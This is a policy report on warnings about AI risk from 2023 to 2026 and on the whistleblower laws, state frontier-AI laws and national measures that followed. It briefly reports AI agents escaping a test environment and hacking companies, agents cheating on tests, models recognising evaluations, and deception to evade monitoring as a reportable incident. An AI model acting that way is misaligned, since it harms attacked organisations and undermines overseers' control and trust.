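1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested equity or other earned benefits.
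2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture in which staff can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. Once a good anonymous process exists, staff should try it first.

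The letter's main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks are "not yet regulated". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give an example. A company's tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases it anyway, with safeguards its staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. It then fires an employee who reports this to a government agency. Since it is unclear whether the company broke any law, the employee may have no claim against it.

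### Whom the laws protect

California already had a statute that protects workers who report violations of law to the government or to their employer. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the statute's most important gap is that it doesn't protect workers who report serious dangers that are not illegal. American legislators have tried to close this gap in two ways, and the European Union has extended an existing law.

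| Measure | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers and others at the company who can act |
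| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's rules on frontier AI | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company who can act |
| The EU's AI Act and its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and trainees | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |

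Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees are protected as long as they reasonably believe that what they report is a violation or security lapse. If a company retaliates, they can complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to federal court if the secretary hasn't decided within 180 days. Those who win get their jobs back, twice the pay they lost and their legal costs. Companies can't use a contract to remove these rights.

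SB 53 covers far fewer situations. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of people the law protects. The law does require the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which partly meets the letter's second request. It also creates new legal duties, which widen the coverage of California's older whistleblower statute, so an employee outside the protected group should be able to rely on that statute when reporting a breach of those duties.

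Neither American measure protects someone who speaks to the public. SB 53 would probably not cover Coxon, both because he helped to train models and because he posted his warning on X. The federal bill would not cover the post either. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill would probably also exclude reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee could safely give Congress the results of a failed test, but might not be protected for telling it that superintelligence will kill everyone.

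European law protects workers who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The information must concern a breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The protection probably does little for an employee in San Francisco, because California law governs their contract.

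### The federal bill's progress and gaps

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate sent it to committee that day and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the most likely way to bring them to a vote. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. But Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) note in *US Federal* that it would pre-empt certain state AI laws, so supporters of whistleblowers might have to accept losing those laws to get the protections.

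Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but find three gaps. Unpaid outside researchers who test models would have no protection, although a company can cut off their access. The bill doesn't say clearly whether taking back equity, which Kokotajlo was threatened with, counts as retaliation. It would also help employees only after they had spoken, and a worker may keep quiet because of a confidentiality agreement without knowing that no court would enforce it. American securities regulators punish companies merely for imposing such agreements, and one company had to pay $18 million.

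Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill could leave employees unprotected if they report violations of state AI law. This gap would matter more now that California and other states regulate frontier AI and Congress has not yet passed a comparable law.

Better protection for employees who speak out would make their warnings weaker evidence of sincerity, because they would risk less. That trade-off is worthwhile if the employee reports facts. An official who receives a test result can demand the company's records and has less need to guess at the employee's motives.

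### How much credit the letter deserves

OpenAI promised in May, before the letter appeared, to abandon its threat to departing employees' equity, so the letter did not cause that change. Piper's reporting and the refusal of people such as Kokotajlo are better explanations. Grassley's bill came 11 months after the letter, so the letter could have had some influence on it.

But Grassley had other reasons to act. He had worked on whistleblower law since at least 1986. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that in 2024 his office obtained a separate whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. He then wrote to Altman about the agreements. The bill's central phrase, "substantial and specific danger", closely matches the letter's complaint about risks that break no law, but it comes from an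 older law protecting federal employees. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 already contained whistleblower protections, so the idea behind SB 53's clauses also predates the letter.

People involved in the debate mostly stress the companies' contracts with staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, justifies the bill by saying that the companies' alleged use of restrictive contracts discourages staff from speaking. Bullock and Arnold say the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince employees and lawmakers that new legislation was needed. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, cites the letter as evidence that the problem is real, but he writes for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill.

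The letter probably helped by explaining why existing law did not fit AI, at a time when a scandal had made legislators willing to listen. It also asked for much less than the pause letter had. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry opposition to the federal bill in 2025, and even some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation favored protecting whistleblowers. The bill then spent more than a year in committee, which suggests that wide agreement and a modest request are not enough to get a law through Congress.

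## What governments did after the warnings of 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, a large group asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI models. No laboratory stopped, but Britain set up a public institute to test AI models, President Biden signed an order that lasted less than 15 months, and California passed a law in 2025 after its governor had vetoed a stronger one. The "Right to Warn" letter, signed by a much smaller group of employees in 2024, made a modest request, and Congress still hasn't passed a law to meet it.

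### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signers called on every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the important developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

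During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard, and nobody knew how to meet it for a large language model. The institute claimed legal precedent for it in a footnote, but cited an international principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker standard.

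The signers also wanted developers to help governments build:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large amounts of computing power
- watermarks that distinguish real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

In the letter, the signers ask whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but they do not use the word "extinction". They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names in its first report, and there were 27,565 by 5 May. Some early names were false. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that someone had shared the letter on social media too soon and people had then maliciously added others to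 the list.

The letter's demand for a six-month pause failed. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the pause was far too short. The demand was also easy to refuse because the pause had to include every important developer, which gave each of them a reason to wait for the rest, and no government had a system for finding out who was training what.

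On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger had suggested the short format so that more people could agree. It worked, and Altman, Gates, Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who in 2009 had reported their colleagues' scepticism about a loss of control, signed too. But the statement contains no policy request, so a minister could endorse it without committing to any particular policy.

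### Britain in 2023

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". In a March 2023 policy paper, the British government called it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. That November it hosted an international summit on their dangers.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
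|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 April | Ministers give the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
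| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes head of the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Delegates meet at Bletchley Park |

The UK government set up and funded the taskforce before the May statement, so the statement caused neither decision. The pause letter came a month before the funding, but the taskforce already existed, and ministers mostly had other reasons for funding it. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes an investment in national capability, better public services and economic growth. Ministers also wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, but they presented safety largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that both would use AI.

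The taskforce's purpose then changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth, an investor, had signed the pause letter and written a widely read newspaper essay in April about the race to "God-like AI". He now controlled money that ministers had set aside mainly to promote AI. This is fairly good evidence that the warnings had some influence, though they were not the only influence. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring. Clifford told a conference in June that hyping apocalyptic risks wasn't usually an effective way to deal with policymakers.

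The May statement may have influenced the summit, but Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the laboratory heads six days before the statement appeared, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak shared the statement online within about a day and said the government was looking at it "very carefully". The government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, issued eight days after the statement, mentions the experts' warning from the previous week, but it also refers to Sunak's meeting with the laboratory heads and to talks among the G7 countries.

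*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a summit to the 2018 Lords committee, which proposed one in London on the ethical use of AI. In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament called for a global summit in an open reply to the pause letter. According to the paper, the three laboratory heads told Sunak in May that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. So the May statement probably gave Sunak a public reason to announce something he was already considering. The statement's effect is hard to separate from that of private lobbying, because all three laboratory heads who met Sunak also signed it.

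Participants gave different explanations for Sunak's focus on existential risk. Dragoș Tudorache, who led work on the European Union's AI Act in the European Parliament, said that Sunak began warning of the danger in earnest only after the March letter. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) quotes him as saying that until then, "In the U.K., everyone was asleep at the wheel." Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose the subject to avoid duplicating the G7's work. Neither man was neutral, since Tudorache was criticising a rival approach to regulation and White was defending his own government. Both explanations could be right. The letter may have drawn Sunak's attention to the danger, and the G7's work may have made it a convenient subject for a summit.

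*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given a week before the summit, contains the clearest trace of the warnings. Sunak quoted the whole May statement and said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many developers gave such warnings. He also told people not to lose sleep over the danger, which he called uncertain and unlikely. He announced a testing institute and declined to "rush to regulate", because he didn't see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Russell had given much the same reason in 2015 for the lack of a movement to regulate AI.

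The warnings of 2014 had far less effect on ministers. By early 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, and officials could try the technology themselves. The warnings of 2023 probably led ministers to pay attention to extinction and contributed to the taskforce's turn towards safety and the timing of the summit. Much of the remaining influence came from ChatGPT and private contacts with the companies.

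### What remained after Bletchley

The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* set out ministers' aim of building agreement on "rapid, international action". At the summit, 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the EU, issued a declaration acknowledging particular risks from the most capable AI. Sunak had invited China despite opposition from hawks in his own party. The delegates also arranged further summits and an expert panel. Bengio, who had signed both warnings, went on to lead the panel and became responsible for the report that governments use as their common summary of the evidence.

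The AI Safety Institute was the first government body of its kind. Some of its staff came from leading laboratories, and it had a much larger budget than its American and European counterparts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he would once have expected such a body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that it ran tests as fast as a start-up. But its work depended on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models.

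Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules. In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want such rules for the most capable systems, but said existing regulators could cope for now. Labour won the election that year after promising legislation, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in July 2025 that it had yet to act.

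In February 2025 Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. On the same day, the UK government added a team on criminal misuse and announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. Ministers still had some fear of losing control of AI. A ministerial statement on the new name cites the report from Bengio's panel as a reason to consider that risks may come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

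British officials quickly came to see the danger as a problem for government, but no government has put a bill on it before Parliament, and Britain still has no law on developing the most capable models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps. Among them are the lack of a legal power to demand access to models, the lack of compulsory incident reporting and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development. The pause letter's signers had asked for several of these measures in 2023.

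The European Union passed the AI Act, which its legislators had worked on for about five years by late 2023. The warnings therefore didn't start it, but they may have influenced its later drafts. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose systems, and negotiators then singled out models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models met. Tudorache and 11 colleagues were working on the Act when they replied to the pause letter. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main concern. Ritchie and colleagues instead attribute the threshold to officials expecting a few very large models to dominate the market.

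### Hearings and promises in Washington

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the pause letter. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own greatest worry. Altman replied by talking about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't answered the question about his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world.

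This exchange supports Nate Soares's complaint about vague warnings. A senator read Altman's plain sentence about human survival and still took it to be about jobs, and Altman did not correct him.

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Russell wanted a regulatory agency, a way to shut down systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and a rule that companies must withdraw systems that did such things. In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for a law that would license the most capable models, create an independent body to oversee them, and make companies legally liable for harm their systems cause.

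The hearings had led to a detailed proposal within four months. But Altman had already requested the senators' central idea, a licence, in May, so an executive deserves at least as much credit as the researchers. Congress did not pass the proposal. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, devoted one of nine private forums that autumn to risk and "doomsday scenarios". The plan he and three colleagues published in May 2024 emphasised research spending much more than new restrictions.

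On 21 July 2023 the White House obtained promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to have outside experts test their models before release, protect models from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated material. The pause letter had proposed both testing and watermarks. But Vice President Kamala Harris had called the heads of four companies to a meeting on 4 May, so talks had begun before the extinction statement. The companies faced no specific penalty for breaking their promises.

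### The executive order and its end

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was about five times the usual estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the rule applied to no existing model. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. Researchers had warned of this danger, but most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

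The order fits the timing test, but it also continued work that Biden's staff had started earlier. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and much of the order's material on discrimination and privacy follows from it. The warnings are more likely to have influenced the rule on very large models, because the pause letter's signers had asked governments to track computing power and capable systems. Specialists had been working on the same idea, and several of them published a detailed proposal for regulating frontier AI in July 2023. In Kingdon's terms, the specialists supplied the policy, while the public warnings helped get the problem recognised.

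Participants' accounts do little to show how much the warnings influenced policy. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Harris publicly resisted the emphasis on extinction. In London on 1 November, she asked whether an elderly man's loss of health insurance because of a faulty algorithm wasn't "existential for him". American officials had clearly heard the same warnings as Sunak in the same months, but they gave them less weight than he did relative to problems they were already working on.

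President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. Biden had based the reporting rule on an existing law about industrial production for national defence, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed turning the rule into a permanent regulation, but it hadn't finished doing so.

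The American AI safety institute announced during the Bletchley summit survived, but the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain also kept its testing body and removed the word "safety" from its name.

### California's SB 1047

In California, organisers of a warning also helped to write a proposal. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was one of the groups that sponsored it. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to:

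- write a safety plan before training and follow it
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm"
- pay for an independent audit every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. Soares summarized the bill as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports, but this leaves out its most demanding provision, the limit on release.

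A developer whose violation led to serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones.

In August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI laboratories later urged the governor to sign it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image database helped start the modern AI boom, opposed the bill in Fortune. She feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for what others did with them, and that universities would suffer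 most because they depend on such models. Legislators had by then limited the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models to copies the developers controlled. This addressed one of her objections, but not her concern about liability. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model would be used for anything risky. He worried that it would give the public a false sense of security, but he also said California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. We can't tell from this public justification how much opposition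 from OpenAI, Google and Meta influenced him.

### From the veto to three state laws

Newsom asked Li and two other experts to advise him on how to regulate the most capable models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report dangerous incidents and allow outside evaluation. Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

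| Law | Decision | Main provisions on catastrophic risk | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Limit on release, shutdown, annual audits | No |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
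| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No, starts at the beginning of 2027 |

SB 53 is therefore the only one of these laws in force. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is threatened. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. In 2015, this kind of deception was a subject for philosophers and a small group of researchers. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers.

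SB 53 gives California no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. A developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the developer of a $200 million model could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation that led to serious harm.

New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with support from Hinton and Bengio. That version would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the limit on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026)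 reports that the state has begun registering developers, and that the main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The pause letter's signers asked for an auditing system in 2023. If the Illinois law takes effect as planned, its audit requirement will begin to apply about five years after that request.

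The warnings had more effect on the state laws than on most of what national governments did. The Center for AI Safety's staff, who had warned about extinction, went on to sponsor SB 1047, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the dispute over it led him to appoint the experts whose advice Wiener used when he wrote SB 53. However, those experts included one of SB 1047's best-known critics, and the companies were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. The researchers who warned of extinction helped get catastrophic risk into state law, but they did not get the restrictions they thought it justified.

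### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demanded more than the six-month pause it had called for earlier. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

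Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again, this time calling for a prohibition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists some much less likely co-signatories, including the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. They had all signed the 2023 statement, which called the risk of extinction a priority but left them free to go on building AI, while a prohibition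 would have applied to their own plans.

Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the statement's opening call for a prohibition. His reading is more plausible if the conditions could be met fairly soon, but the statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree, who would count them, or how anyone would measure public consent. Legislators would have to decide all of this. They would also need a way to recognise superintelligence before anyone built it, because a law that applied only to a finished system would come too late.

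The institute released the statement with a poll of Americans, which found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Some of the other 95% may have had no opinion, or may have wanted only modest rules.

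By December 2026, no government had adopted the prohibition. Alex Sobel's private member's bill in the British Parliament came closest to the signers' demand, but the government had already rejected a ban in September.

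## What followed the warnings from inside the laboratories in 2026

The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people in the industry made a milder request, asking the American government for the means to slow AI development if necessary. Six weeks later one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. The post drew far more attention than earlier resignations over AI safety. Senators from both parties promised to act, but by early December Congress had not passed a law in response.

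### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the frontier laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and warned of "a real risk" that AI systems would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and stresses that the employees asked for preparation, not an immediate change of pace.

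Such tools would address a weakness of the 2023 pause letter, which gave developers no way to check whether the others had stopped. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that would make a slowdown verifiable and apply to every company at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

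When akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day, it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, so these percentages don't show what share of researchers signed.

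In 2025 a safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that more than 50 laboratory employees would join Geoffrey Hinton in speaking out. More than 20 times as many signed this statement, but signing it was much easier because it does not mention extinction and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Both companies had already called for ways to slow development in June, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore carried little risk for most signers, though 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, which suggests that some were still worried.

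The wording also let people who disagreed sign together. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to slow down. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, a third OpenAI signer, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

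Nate Soares called the statement "softpedaling". Its signers want time to "address emerging risks", which he thought the public would take to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant machines replacing humanity. He wrote that a bridge's engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring while experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought a blunter text would have lost important signatures.

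Officials also heard from companies with other priorities. Willison describes a letter of 24 July urging the government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eventually 235 companies signed it. Nvidia and Amazon were among them, and OpenAI joined later. A company can consistently support both letters, but a coordinated slowdown would be harder to enforce if anyone could download and improve a near-frontier model. In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China, which might become part of the international effort the employees wanted.

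### Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. He also said he was leaving the industry. As Stanciuc points out, Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He argued that:

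- the safety work is inadequate for the pressure the companies are under
- researchers see the danger but continue because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop
- private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems

The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he wanted a coordinated slowdown and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

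He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". He also said that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. The post's main factual claim was about what researchers believe, which his former colleagues were well placed to confirm or deny.

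Several Anthropic researchers confirmed Coxon's account. The next day Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. He later said he considered existing models low risk and was worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their colleague Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, and that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible competitors.

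Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused in 2023 of "the loudest silence", joined OpenAI's board on 9 September. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that, without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of superintelligence and "most people could die".

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views on 9 September and more than 150 million a day later, according to Fortune (2026). X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people saw it. Polls later in the month found no jump in the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast. Fortune's reporter complained that doomsday posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That may be true of ordinary readers, but members of Congress already had several bills to consider.

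### Whether the resignation led to the Senate bill

On 10 September, the news outlet Semafor reported that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Semafor's sources said Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill.

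*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but does not credit them with the bill, which it describes as already in the works. Gold's sources said only that the bill was the one viable option before 2027 and might appear within days. AI companies and campaigners were already commenting on a draft.

The senators' plans were also public before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, Klobuchar told a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Coxon posted his warning nearly six weeks later, so it did not prompt their plans. It may have made them hurry or encouraged others to join, possibly including Cruz, whom Whitford does not mention.

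*Pacing the Frontier* is not a much better candidate. It appeared only two days before Klobuchar spoke. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released a draft of their own in June, which, according to Semafor, included independent safety audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

In their own explanations, politicians more often cite the break-ins by AI agents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, then reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows what some politicians said or did around the time of Coxon's post.

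| Who | What they did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of three state AI safety laws | Issued a joint statement on 3 September | Agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned inquiry | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, Democratic senator | Asked for a vote on their bill to assess AI systems | "Rogue AI agent swarms" |
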